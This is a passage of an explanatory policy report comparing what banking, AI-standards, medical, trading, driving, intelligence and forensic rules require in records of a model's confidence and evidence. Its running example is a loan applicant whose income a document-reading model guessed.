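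The same draft has clauses on interventions triggered by alerts and on retrospective review. Low confidence could trigger an alert, which the logging standard might then treat as an event. Retrospective review is a more direct reason to store confidence information. Someone checking Applicant B's refusal a month later would need to know what the loan officer saw. If the screen showed a range of 0.12 to 0.58 and nobody kept it, the reviewer could not tell whether the officer had ignored a warning or never received one.

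The oversight draft also has a clause on documentation requirements for biometric systems. The Act requires a record of who verified a match but not of what they found, as the previous section noted, and this clause could fill that gap.

### A separate project on uncertainty

ISO and IEC have a separate project, TS 25223, on uncertainty quantification, meaning methods for estimating how unsure an AI system is about its outputs. A TS, or technical specification, is for subjects that may not be ready for a full international standard. ISO's publication lists for June and July 2026 do not include TS 25223. Germany already has a document on uncertainty quantification in machine learning, DIN SPEC 92005. A DIN SPEC is also less than a full standard, and a small group can write one without the broad consensus that a full standard needs.

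The standards work on logging and the work on uncertainty are barely connected. The 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 24970 has no normative references. CEN-CENELEC list three in prEN 18229-1, covering quality management, AI logging and risk management, but none on uncertainty. A provider could follow both logging drafts without opening either document on uncertainty, unless its own risk assessment gave it a reason to.

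*Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, a paper from February 2026, says that log schemas, the templates that define a log's fields, can include information on confidence or calibration. That is consistent with ISO/IEC's broad definition of a log, but providers can decide whether to include it. Calibration also describes the system as a whole, so it fits awkwardly into a single log entry. The entry could more sensibly record the model version and refer to that version's latest calibration test.

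A confidence field added to the logging standard would need to state the coverage and method behind each number, because the number alone could mean different things. The range of 0.12 to 0.58 for Applicant B covers 90% of the probability. If belief again follows a bell curve on the log-odds scale, its median is about 0.30, and a range covering only 50% would run from about 0.21 to 0.41. Both ranges describe the same state of knowledge, but an auditor who saw the narrower one without its coverage would think the bank knew much more about Applicant B than it did. An uncertainty standard is the natural place to define coverage and method.

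The doubt about Applicant B's income arose in the document reader, so even a well-defined field in the scoring system's log would not capture it. The log would show it only if the document reader passed it on, or if someone made the optional annotation compulsory for inferred figures.

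## What do banking rules on models require?

Banks used statistical models to decide on loans long before the AI Act, and their supervisors have written extensively about the risks. The main texts in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and the EU do not require a bank to record how confident a model was in each decision. US guidance used to recommend ranges in place of single estimates, but the agencies dropped that passage in April 2026. Lending rules come closer to covering the evidence behind a decision, especially the US duty to give refused borrowers specific reasons and the EU duty to verify a borrower's income.

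### What US regulators dropped in 2026

In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on "model risk", the risk of harm from decisions based on wrong or misused models. Bankers call it SR 11-7, after the number of the Federal Reserve's letter. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in 2017, with technical changes, as *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*.

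Under that guidance, understanding a model's uncertainty and accounting for it were "important outcomes" of developing and using the model. A confidence interval around the model's point estimate was one way to quantify that uncertainty. The guidance also recommended a range of outputs as "a useful way to signal model uncertainty and avoid spurious precision". Applicant B's figure of 0.31 is an example of spurious precision, since it has two decimal places but the plausible range runs from 0.12 to 0.58.

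When a bank could not quantify the uncertainty, the guidance suggested being cautious, for example by making the output more severe. This protects the bank but not the applicant. Moving Applicant B's estimate towards the top of the range would make refusal more likely, whereas a phone call to the employer might remove the reason for it.

The new guidance, SR 26-2, is much shorter than the old. The Federal Reserve issued it jointly with the other two agencies as *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

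| Subject | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Model uncertainty | Banks should understand it and account for it | A warning that using a model beyond its purpose adds uncertainty |
| Ranges and confidence intervals | Recommended as useful | Not mentioned |
| Outcomes analysis | A core part of validation | Kept, in less detail |
| Inputs while the model is in use | Banks should verify that they remain accurate and complete | Monitoring should allow for changes in "data relevance" |
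| Staff overriding the model | Banks should document the reasons and track the results | Not mentioned |
| Documentation | Detailed enough for a newcomer to understand the model | Two sentences on why it helps |
| Periodic review | At least once a year | Timing depends on the model |

The deletion of the passage on ranges matters less for output-level records than it seems, because the 2011 guidance did not call for a stored range for every applicant. The guidance was meant to show decision makers how uncertain a model was, and a bank could do that with a report on how the estimates changed under different assumptions. The agencies also cut nearly everything else, so they may have just wanted a shorter document. SR 26-2 still states that effective model use depends on a clear understanding of the model's limitations.

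Losing the lines on overrides may matter more, because they did concern single outputs. If a loan officer had phoned Applicant B's employer and then approved the loan against the model's advice, the bank would have been expected under the 2011 guidance to document the override, examine the officer's reason and track whether the borrower repaid. With enough such cases, the bank might have noticed that officers kept overriding the model when a payslip was incomplete.

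SR 26-2 also carries less force than the 2011 guidance. Neither is law, but the 2011 guidance told banks to make their policies consistent with "supervisory expectations". Under SR 26-2, non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism", although a footnote preserves the agencies' power to act on violations of law and on unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk. The agencies expect SR 26-2 to be most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models at the same time.

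Examiners also have less freedom to object to missing paperwork than they did before August 2026. That month, the OCC (2026) and the FDIC issued a joint rule on unsafe or unsound practices and "matters requiring attention", a type of formal supervisory warning. Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks* reports that the regulators want examiners to focus on material financial risks rather than process and documentation. To criticise a bank for not storing its ranges, an examiner would probably have to show that the omission threatened the bank's finances.

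### How outcomes analysis works

Outcomes analysis compares a model's outputs with what later happened. It is the main reason that supervisors can check a model without a confidence record for each case. One common form is back-testing, which uses a period whose data the bank did not use to build the model. For a credit model, it could work like this:

1. The bank defines the outcome, such as default within 12 months, and selects a group of loans.
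2. It retrieves the default probability that the model gave each borrower, p_i.
3. It adds these up to get the expected number of defaults.
4. It works out how far the actual number could differ from this by chance.
5. After 12 months, it counts the defaults.
6. If the count is outside the range, it investigates whether the model omits something important, has some other error or was merely unlucky.

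If one borrower's default has no bearing on another's, the calculation for steps 3 and 4 is

expected defaults = Σ p_i

variance = Σ p_i (1 − p_i)

Suppose the bank made 1,000 loans to people whose estimate was 0.10. It should expect 100 defaults, with a standard deviation of about 9.5, so about 95% of the time the count should be between 81 and 119. A count of 112 would be unremarkable, while 150 would need explaining. (In reality a recession makes many people default together, so the range should be wider.)

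The interval of 81 to 119 applies to the group as a whole, not to any single borrower. According to the FDIC text, the purpose of back-testing is "to test the model, not individual forecast values". The bank needs each borrower's score and outcome, but it does not need to know how certain each score was.

The mathematics explains why. Let P be a borrower's true probability of default, which the bank does not know, and let p be the average of its beliefs about P. If the outcome is 1 for default and 0 for repayment, its variance is

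E[P(1 − P)] + Var(P) = p(1 − p)

The spread of P cancels out, so a borrower with a narrow range and one with a wide range but the same p contribute equally to the mean and variance of the number of defaults, provided that p is right on average and the errors for different borrowers are unrelated. This makes outcomes analysis convenient, but it also means the analysis cannot be used to distinguish an Applicant A from an Applicant B.

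The errors may well be related, in which case a record of the evidence is useful. Suppose a language model guessed the incomes of 200 of the 1,000 borrowers, and its guesses were usually too high. Among the other 800, 80 default, as expected. Among the 200, 38 default, nearly twice the expected 20. The total of 118 is just inside the range, so the model passes.

If the bank had stored the source of each income, it could have tested the 200 separately. The range for that group is about 12 to 28, and 38 is far outside it. A bank could also group borrowers by the width of their ranges, but this would expose the problem only if the ranges reflected the doubt about income. (Checking whether the ranges themselves are accurate takes other tests, which a later section covers.)

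Loans can also take years to go bad. The 2011 guidance therefore recommended supplementing full back-testing with "early warning" measures, which for a loan might include missed first payments. Neither method can test the refusals of Applicants A and B, because a refused loan leaves no record of repayment or default.

### Language models and the missing request for information

SR 26-2 does not cover generative AI, which produces text or other content, or agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. A footnote calls both "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance does apply to other AI models. If the bank in the example were a large American one, the guidance would cover its scoring model but not the language model that read Applicant B's payslip, even though the doubt about Applicant B arose in that reading.

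The 2011 guidance would have dealt with this better. It defined a model as a quantitative method that uses statistical or similar techniques to turn input data into quantitative estimates, which arguably includes a language model that turns a payslip into an income figure. Banks were also expected to evaluate how one model's results affect other models that use them as inputs. SR 26-2 keeps a weaker version of this. It counts poor inputs as a source of risk in the model that receives them, so someone validating the scoring model could still ask where the income figures came from. Its footnote leaves banks to choose suitable controls for the tools it excludes.

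When the three agencies issued SR 26-2, they planned to publish a request for information "in the near future" on model risk in general and banks' use of AI in particular, including generative and agentic AI. On 9 July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), a consultancy briefing, still described the request as planned. It does not appear to have been published by early December, so nobody outside the agencies knows whether it will cover confidence or evidence. The Federal Reserve, CFPB, FDIC, NCUA and OCC (2021) had earlier asked how financial institutions used and controlled AI.

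In November, the OCC (2026) published a framework to help its examiners evaluate banks' use of "super intelligence", the US government's new term for AI. The framework is mainly about generative and agentic systems, and it covers uses including credit decisions. It suggests classifying systems by the consequences of failure rather than by sophistication. By that test, a payslip reader is more than a clerical tool, because a wrong income figure can lead a bank to refuse someone a loan.

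Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that data governance may include data quality and "lineage", meaning where data came from and what happened to it on the way. This can extend to new data that an AI system creates, such as Applicant B's income, so an examiner could reasonably ask how the bank keeps track of guessed figures. The framework has a component on documentation and auditability, but Morrison Foerster notes that it sets no enforceable standards and creates no new expectations for banks.

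Banks may face such questions anyway. Regulators had begun asking about AI in routine examinations by June, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026) reports that, in September, the umbrella group for state supervisors published questions that examiners may put to banks and documents they may request. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, many of which are too small for SR 26-2 to be very relevant.

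### Reasons for refusing a loan

US lenders must create one record about each refusal. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally gives a lender 30 days from receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. A lender that refuses a consumer must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that they can request them. The lender cannot simply say that the applicant failed to reach the required score.

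Under the regulation's official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe the factors that the lender considered or scored. The lender can choose them in more than one way. One is to compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, and name the factors with the largest shortfalls. For example, if Applicant B scored 12 points for income and 30 for credit history, and people who only just passed averaged 25 and 33, the main reason would be income.

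This method would give the same reason to Applicant A, who had the same income figure. The commentary also says that a lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so the letter to Applicant B need not mention the guess.

The regulation's sample form distinguishes a weak application from weak evidence by listing "income insufficient for amount of credit requested" and "unable to verify income" as separate reasons. The second better describes the problem with Applicant B's application, but the bank could not honestly use it, because nobody had tried to verify the income and the model did not consider whether anyone had. If the bank had a policy of refusing people whose income it couldn't verify, it would have to give that reason. Regulation B therefore produces a record of weak evidence only when the lender treats that weakness as a reason to refuse.

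For 25 months after notifying a consumer, lenders must keep the notice, the reasons, the application and any other written or recorded information they used to evaluate the application. That should include the incomplete payslip, and an examiner who compared it with the log would find that €2,450 is not on the payslip. Checking every applicant this way would be slow, but it could expose the guess even if the scoring system never recorded making one. The retention duty would also cover a confidence range if the lender had recorded it and used it in the decision, but it does not require anyone to calculate one.

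Regulation B also has a procedure for incomplete applications, which might have helped Applicant B more than any letter of refusal. A lender must use reasonable diligence to obtain the information it regularly considers. If something is missing that the applicant could supply, the lender can send a notice naming it and setting a deadline. Here the lender would request a complete payslip. But a language model that fills gaps can make an incomplete application look complete, so nobody thinks to send the notice.

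In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes Regulation B, proposed amending its provisions on discrimination claims based on a policy's effects, lenders discouraging people from applying, and credit programmes for particular groups. The proposal would not change the rules on giving reasons and retaining records.

### The UK and Canada

The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority set out its expectations in supervisory statement SS1/23, which took effect in May 2024. The statement applies to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. It counts tools with qualitative outputs as models and has no exemption for generative AI, so an AI tool that reads payslips could be covered.

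SS1/23 expects documentation detailed enough for an independent expert to understand a model and replicate its results. It deals with uncertainty partly through "post-model adjustments", changes a bank makes to outputs when the model does not adequately reflect some risk or uncertainty. Suppose a bank added 0.05 to the default probability of everyone whose income a language model had guessed. The bank would need to justify and document the adjustment, and it would need to know which incomes were guesses in order to apply it. A bank that made no such adjustment would not need a record of which incomes were guesses.

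Canada's Guideline E-23, which the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions published in final form in September 2025, takes effect on 1 May 2027. It covers insurers as well as banks and explicitly counts AI and machine-learning methods as models. Institutions should document their models throughout their life and understand where the data comes from. A Canadian bank would therefore find it harder than an American one to deny responsibility for the payslip reader.

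Both regimes are better suited than SR 26-2 to a system that combines a language model with a conventional credit model. But they still rely mainly on records about the system as a whole, and neither requires a bank to store a range or a list of evidence for every decision.

### The rules for a European bank

The bank in the example lends in euros, so EU law matters most to the two applicants. The European Banking Authority's 2020 guidelines on loan origination explain in more detail how banks should apply to lending the governance rules that satisfy the AI Act's monitoring duty. Under the guidelines, banks that use automated models in credit decisions should understand the models' limitations and ensure that inputs and outputs are traceable and auditable. An income figure with no recorded source is hardly traceable, so the bank has a good reason to record which figures are guesses, though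 the guidelines do not specify a field for this.

EU capital rules address confidence more directly. A bank that uses its own estimates of default to calculate its capital must add a "margin of conservatism" related to the expected range of estimation errors. The margin must be larger where the data or methods are less satisfactory. The bank must therefore consider how wrong its estimates might be, but it does this for groups of similar borrowers. The margin goes into the capital calculation and need not appear in the record of any one loan application.

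The EU's 2023 directive on consumer credit, whose rules apply from 20 November 2026, helps Applicant B most. Lenders must assess creditworthiness using relevant and accurate information about income and expenses. They must verify that information appropriately, using independent documents if necessary, and document and keep it. The bank verified Applicant A's information by contacting the employer. A language model's guess about the missing part of a payslip is not verification on any ordinary reading.

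The bank could argue that the duty exists to stop people from borrowing more than they can repay, so it does not need to verify an income before refusing a loan. That argument would be weak if the bank refused the loan because of the income figure. It is less clear whether the bank must record how it verified each item, and not just the information itself, but without such a record it would struggle to prove that it had verified anything. The directive also lets consumers ask for human intervention when a lender's assessment involves automated processing of personal data, so Applicant B could ask for someone to look at a complete payslip.

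## What must be recorded in medicine, trading and driving?

None of the main US medical rules, EU trading rules or UN driving rules requires a record of how confident a system was in a single output, and very few require a record of the evidence behind it. European exchanges must store the identity of the algorithm behind an order, but not the reason for the order. Cars that drive themselves on motorways must log a very broad reason for some events. The US has required health-software companies to disclose what their predictive tools rest on in general, but that duty ends on 28 December 2026.

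### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates much of the AI that helps diagnose and treat patients, such as software that looks for tumours in scans. The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) recommends that manufacturers applying to sell such a device include information on the model, its data, its validation, the user interface and plans for monitoring performance.

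Manufacturers report uncertainty mainly in their performance claims, which should include confidence intervals. Suppose a device finds 180 of the 200 tumours in a test set. Its sensitivity, the share of tumours it detects, is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 85% to 93%. That interval reflects the size of the test and does not help a radiologist tell which new scans the device will misread.

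A device can also give each finding its own confidence score, and the manufacturer would need to explain that score and show that users understand it. But a manufacturer normally applies before the device is in ordinary use, so the application can't contain confidence scores from later patients. A monitoring plan could rely on those scores if the manufacturer chose to store them.

The guidance is still a draft, and even the final version will not be binding. In October, Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finalising it was among the FDA's top priorities for the fiscal year ending in September 2027. In August, the FDA (2026) also asked for comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI, including how to monitor them after they go on sale.

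A separate FDA regulation does require records about single events. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions that may involve their devices, usually within 30 days of learning of them. The report identifies the device, describes what happened and gives the manufacturer's evaluation. It has no dedicated field for the confidence of an AI output, although a manufacturer could include it in the description. The duty also depends on someone connecting the harm to the device. If software misses a small tumour and a doctor finds it two years later, nobody may think to check the software's output for the first scan.

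A 2016 US law exempts software that makes recommendations to clinicians from FDA regulation as a medical device if it meets several conditions. One condition is that the clinician can independently review the basis for each recommendation. The developer therefore has to show the clinician that basis, but does not have to store it. Software that analyses medical images cannot use this exemption.

### The label on predictive tools

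Hospitals' electronic health records often include predictive tools, such as alerts that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies health-record software. Certification is voluntary for developers, but hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes.

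Since January 2025, developers of certified software have had to give users 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool they supply. People often compare these to a nutrition label. *Decision support interventions* (2024), ONC's guide to the requirement, reproduces the full list. It includes:

- who developed the tool and who paid for it;
- what it produces, and whether that is a prediction, a recommendation or something else;
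- which patients it is for, and its known risks and limitations;
- how the developer selected the training data, and how relevant those data are to the place of use;
- who tested the tool on outside data, and how;
- how valid and fair its results were on the developer's own test data, on outside data and on local data.

This is a lot of information about evidence, but only at the system level. Suppose a patient's blood test for lactate, a common warning sign of sepsis, has not come back, so a sepsis tool uses a typical value instead. The label would be the same as for a patient with a complete set of tests.

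For some attributes, including outside validation, the software did have to indicate on the label when information was not available. A hospital could then distinguish a tool with no outside testing from one whose developer had left out the results. The same kind of marker would be useful in an output-level record, such as one for a single loan decision, where it would show that Applicant B's income was unverified.

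The same regulation also requires a record of single events, but only for "evidence-based" interventions, which apply published research or clinical guidelines, such as a reminder that a patient is due for a vaccine. Software must let users give feedback on these interventions and must make that feedback exportable, along with the intervention, the action taken, the user, the date and the location. The requirement leaves out predictive tools, for which an event record would be most informative because a prediction's reliability can vary a great deal from patient to patient.

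### Why the US dropped the label

ONC proposed abolishing the label in December 2025. Its summary of the proposal, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, listed 34 of the 60 certification criteria for removal and seven for revision, including a plan to "fully remove" the AI label. The final rule was published in October 2026. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the rule removes only 14 criteria but still abolishes the label for predictive tools and the duty to manage their risks. The rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to GAO's report on it to Congress, *Department of Health and Human Services*.

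Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) summarises ONC's reasons: clinicians rarely opened the labels while treating patients, compliance costs discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and a federal rule against discrimination. The $1.55 billion the government expects to save is for the whole deregulatory package, not the labels alone.

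A large majority of public comments opposed the change. Some commenters argued that the main readers had always been the hospital staff who choose tools and check their safety, not clinicians at the bedside. This is a good objection, because a committee deciding whether to buy a tool may need a description of its training data even if a doctor on a night shift has little use for one. How often clinicians read a record is therefore a poor measure of its value to auditors, and the same would be true of a log of confidence scores. ONC's point about cost is harder to dismiss, because developers had to keep every label up to date whether or not anyone read it.

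Hospitals can still ask for the same information in their contracts, as Nonalgorithmic recommends. A large hospital group may well get it, but a small rural hospital has less bargaining power and may have no one to evaluate the answers.

Nonalgorithmic also describes a case in which very simple records of an AI's outputs were revealing. Medicare, the US public health insurer for older and disabled people, is testing AI in six states to help decide whether to approve certain treatments in advance. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained records of the scheme through a lawsuit. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the approval rate rose to 84% after clinicians' review. Clinicians therefore approved about 58% of the requests that the AI had not (22 of every 38).

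Calculating this required only the AI's result and the final decision, not a confidence score. But the 58% could mean that the AI was bad at recognising valid requests, or that it was properly passing doubtful ones to people. A stored reason for each case, such as "scan report missing", would help an auditor tell which.

### Trading

MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment markets, has two relevant technical standards. RTS 24 covers the order data that exchanges and other trading venues must keep, and RTS 6 covers investment firms that trade by algorithm. The AI Act does not list trading among its high-risk uses, so its Article 12 adds no requirements for an ordinary trading algorithm.

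The record of each order includes the financial instrument, price, quantity, time, the firm that submitted the order and any later change, cancellation or execution. The fastest venues must keep their clocks within 100 microseconds of official time. RTS 24 also requires one field for the person or algorithm that made the investment decision and another for the person or algorithm responsible for carrying it out. For example, one algorithm might decide to buy 50,000 shares and another might split the purchase into small orders.

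A related standard on transaction reports requires firms to give each algorithm a code unique to its software or trading strategy, and to use that code consistently. A regulator investigating strange price movements can therefore collect everything one algorithm did across different shares and markets. Venues must keep their order data for at least five years. Firms that use high-frequency techniques, which involve sending very large numbers of orders at great speed, must keep detailed order records for five years.

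None of these records has a field for why the algorithm placed an order or how confident its forecast was. RTS 6 also requires firms to test their algorithms, monitor them in real time, validate them every year and record material changes to their software. Regulators can ask a firm to describe its strategies, parameters and risk controls. These rules help explain how an algorithm works in general, but they do not require firms to keep the forecast behind an individual order.

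An investigator may be able to reconstruct a simple algorithm's forecast. If the algorithm buys whenever a share falls 2% below its ten-minute average, anyone with the right version of the software and the market data can run it again. Reconstructing the forecast is much harder if the algorithm reads the news. In April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to post a false report of explosions at the White House, and the S&P 500 index of US shares briefly lost about $136 billion. If something similar happened on a European exchange today, the order records would show which algorithms sold and exactly when, but not that an algorithm had relied on one unconfirmed post.

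There is a reasonable case for leaving confidence out of trading records. Regulators mostly use them to detect market abuse, such as placing large orders and cancelling them to mislead other traders, and the pattern of orders is often the best evidence of that. A firm that trades its own money on bad forecasts also bears the losses, whereas a bank that refuses a good borrower because of a bad estimate harms the borrower. This argument is weaker when a firm trades for clients or when many algorithms rely on the same faulty source, because other people then bear much of the loss. When algorithms share a source, recording that source would be the most useful addition, more useful than a confidence score.

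### Crash recorders and automated driving

A car's *event data recorder* stores a few seconds of data around a crash, including speed, braking, seat belt use and airbag deployment. The EU requires one in new cars. The US does not, but it regulates what a recorder must store if a manufacturer installs one. US rules originally required five seconds of data before the crash, with two readings a second for items such as speed. A rule issued in December 2024 extends this to 20 seconds, with ten readings a second, for future vehicles. The more frequent readings will show the car's movement in more detail, but they won't show what its software had detected.

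The *data storage system for automated driving* is for cars that can drive themselves in certain conditions. UN Regulation 157 requires it in cars with an automated lane-keeping system, which steers, accelerates and brakes on motorways while the driver stays ready to take over. Its purpose is to show how the system and the driver interacted. The original version of the regulation requires an entry for each of these events:

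| Event | Reason or detail recorded |
|---|---|
| System switched on | None |
| System switched off | Driver used the off switch, or overrode the steering, accelerator or brakes |
| System asks the driver to take over | Planned event, unplanned event, driver unavailable, driver absent or unbelted, system failure, or driver used the brakes or accelerator |
| System reduces or suppresses the driver's input | None |
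| Emergency manoeuvre starts | None |
| Emergency manoeuvre ends | None |
| Crash recorder receives a trigger | None |
| System detects a collision | None |
| System begins a minimum-risk manoeuvre, such as slowing to a stop | None |
| Severe failure of the lane-keeping system | None |
| Severe failure of the vehicle | None |

Each entry also has a date and time, and the recorder must make it possible to identify the software version. Later versions of the regulation allow automated lane changes and add events for them.

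The list does not include perception confidence, meaning how confident the system was in what its sensors had detected. The reason codes come closest to recording evidence, but they are very broad. Under the regulation, an "unplanned event" can be roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings or an approaching emergency vehicle. If a car issues a takeover request and then crashes, the same code could be recorded whether the system had correctly identified an ambulance or had failed to find the lane.

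US crash investigators have asked for more data, though not specifically on how confident the system was. After a fatal 2016 crash in Florida involving a Tesla on Autopilot, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) urged the Department of Transportation to define the data that investigators need from automated control systems. The recommendation focused on who or what was controlling the vehicle, and on how often and for how long the system acted.

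### What investigators learned in Tempe

The NTSB had much more detailed data on a crash two years later. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, with a human operator at the wheel, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The car had radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. It stored this much detail because Uber was still developing the system. The NTSB used the data to reconstruct how the software had classified Herzberg before the impact.

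| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between not moving and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown | Not moving, partly in the car's way |
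| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's lane |

The software first detected Herzberg when the car was about 110 metres away, travelling at 44 mph. It planned to steer around her 1.5 seconds before impact, but by 1.2 seconds before impact that was no longer possible. Uber had programmed the system to delay emergency braking for one second in such situations, to avoid braking hard for false alarms. The car was still going at 39 mph when it hit her.

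The timeline showed that each time the classification changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. Because of this serious design fault, it repeatedly treated Herzberg as a new, stationary object, even though she was moving steadily across the road. The NTSB also found that the software did not allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Investigators could see both problems from the recorded sequence of classifications and predicted paths, but could not have seen either from a single confidence score at the moment of impact.

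The changing labels suggest that the classification was uncertain, but the published timeline does not give probabilities, which would help engineers tell which part of the system to fix. If the label had changed from "vehicle, 52%" to "other, 51%", the classifier's output would have shown the uncertainty, and the fault would lie in planning software that did not account for it. If the label had changed from "vehicle, 98%" to "other, 97%", the classifier's confidence would have been badly misleading, and even cautious planning software would have had no warning.

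The NTSB attributed the crash primarily to the operator, who had been looking at a phone, and listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures among the contributing factors. The kinds of data that the two mandatory recorders store would have supported the finding about the operator better than the one about Uber. They would have shown that the automated system was on, that the operator took the wheel just before impact and that the car had barely slowed, but not that the software had been tracking Herzberg for more than five seconds.

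Storing this kind of data need not be very expensive. Suppose a car tracks 100 objects and updates each one ten times a second. It would produce 3.6 million classifications an hour, which is a lot to keep for every journey. But the 30 seconds around a collision or an emergency manoeuvre would contain only 30,000. At 100 bytes each, including a confidence score and a predicted path, they would take up about 3 megabytes, roughly the size of a photograph. (Raw camera and lidar data would take up far more.)

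### How the rules compare

| Rules | Record of each event | Confidence in the output | Evidential basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA draft guidance on AI devices | None required | Intervals for average performance only | Training and test data for the device |
| FDA incident reports | Device, event and manufacturer's evaluation | No field | Only if the description includes it |
| US label for predictive tools, until 28 December 2026 | None for predictive tools | Average performance only | Training data and validation of the tool |
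| MiFID II order records | Order, time, and the person or algorithm responsible | No | No |
| Event data recorders | Speed, braking, seat belts and airbags | No | No |
| UN Regulation 157 | Changes of control, emergencies and failures | No | Broad reason codes for some events |

The trading and driving rules produce good records of who or what acted, and when. Even the reason codes in Regulation 157 mostly help establish whether the driver or the car was responsible. The medical rules deal more with how far people should trust a system, but they rely on its average performance, much as bank guidance does. The Tempe data recorded both a single event and how the software had interpreted it, and they existed because engineers wanted them to improve the car.

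## How do professions that must state their confidence do it?

Some professions have long recorded how confident they are in a conclusion or what it rests on, which the rules on trading and driving leave out. US intelligence analysts state how likely a judgement is to be right and, separately, how good the evidence for it is. Many forensic scientists report how strongly a finding favours one account of events over another. Financial auditors rarely put a figure on their confidence, but they must keep enough evidence for an outsider to follow how they reached their conclusions. The best data on whether such records help come from intelligence work, where researchers have compared analysts' stated probabilities with what later happened.

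### Intelligence analysis

In October 2002, US intelligence agencies published an estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes that proved badly wrong. According to the National Intelligence University (2024), the estimate used confidence levels without explaining them. Partly in response, Congress passed a law in 2004 requiring reviews of whether intelligence reports properly express uncertainty.

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, sets the current rules in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015). Analysts who express a likelihood in words must use one of two sets of terms.

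| First set | Second set | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

Analysts should also indicate their confidence in the basis for the judgement, usually as high, moderate or low. This confidence can depend on the quantity and quality of the sources and on how well the analyst understands the topic. Analysts use "likelihood" for what previous sections called confidence, and "confidence" for the strength of a judgement's basis. The directive bars them from putting a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence.

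An analyst following these rules would write that Applicant A and Applicant B are both "unlikely" to default, since 31% falls between 20% and 45%. In the next sentence, the analyst would express high confidence for Applicant A and low confidence for Applicant B, because B's income was a guess. The bank's log is missing the information in that second sentence. But the likelihood terms are too coarse for the bank, because an applicant at 0.22, whom the bank would accept, is also "unlikely" to default.

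Directive 206, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, covers how analysts document their evidence. When a specific judgement depends on a source, they must cite it in a numbered endnote with enough detail for a reader to find the source. They must also describe anything that affects the source's quality, such as its age, possible bias or incompleteness. The directive strongly encourages them to summarise the strengths and weaknesses of the sources as a whole. The agency must generally keep a record of any source that might disappear, such as a web page or a phone call, for at least a year.

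Agencies have found sources easier to standardise than confidence levels. The National Intelligence University's paper, written in 2019, reports that agencies used the same three confidence levels but disagreed on the criteria for them, and that analysts seemed to choose "moderate" by default. The paper argues that likelihood and confidence are distinct but not fully separable. It calls it nonsensical to say with low confidence that something will "almost certainly" happen.

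The arithmetic supports this, because very wide ranges are possible only towards the middle of the scale. If an analyst's estimates of a probability average 95%, there can be at most a 10% chance that the true probability is below 50%, since a higher chance would bring the average below 95%.

Analysts may not use the official terms much, either. In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former analyst recalls that only a tiny percentage of the thousands of assessments they wrote or edited used the framework. The former analyst wants four probability bands instead of seven, which might suit analysts but would make the terms even coarser.

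These directives now affect AI as well. ODNI's Directive 505 on artificial intelligence (2025) requires agencies to design and deploy AI, where relevant, so that staff can follow Directives 203 and 206. Agencies must also keep data traceable from an AI system's inputs to its outputs as far as practicable. Staff remain accountable for any analysis they derive from AI. The directive does not require a confidence field, but an analyst could hardly describe the quality of a source if the AI tool did not show which source it used. A separate ODNI standard from December 2024 covers how to cite AI-generated reporting, according to Federal News Network.

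### Forensic science

A forensic scientist often has to say how far a finding, such as a shoe mark or a DNA profile, supports the claim that it came from a particular person. The usual measure is the *likelihood ratio*, which compares how probable the evidence E is under two competing hypotheses:

LR = P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂)

The ratio then updates whatever odds the court started with:

odds after the evidence = LR × odds before the evidence

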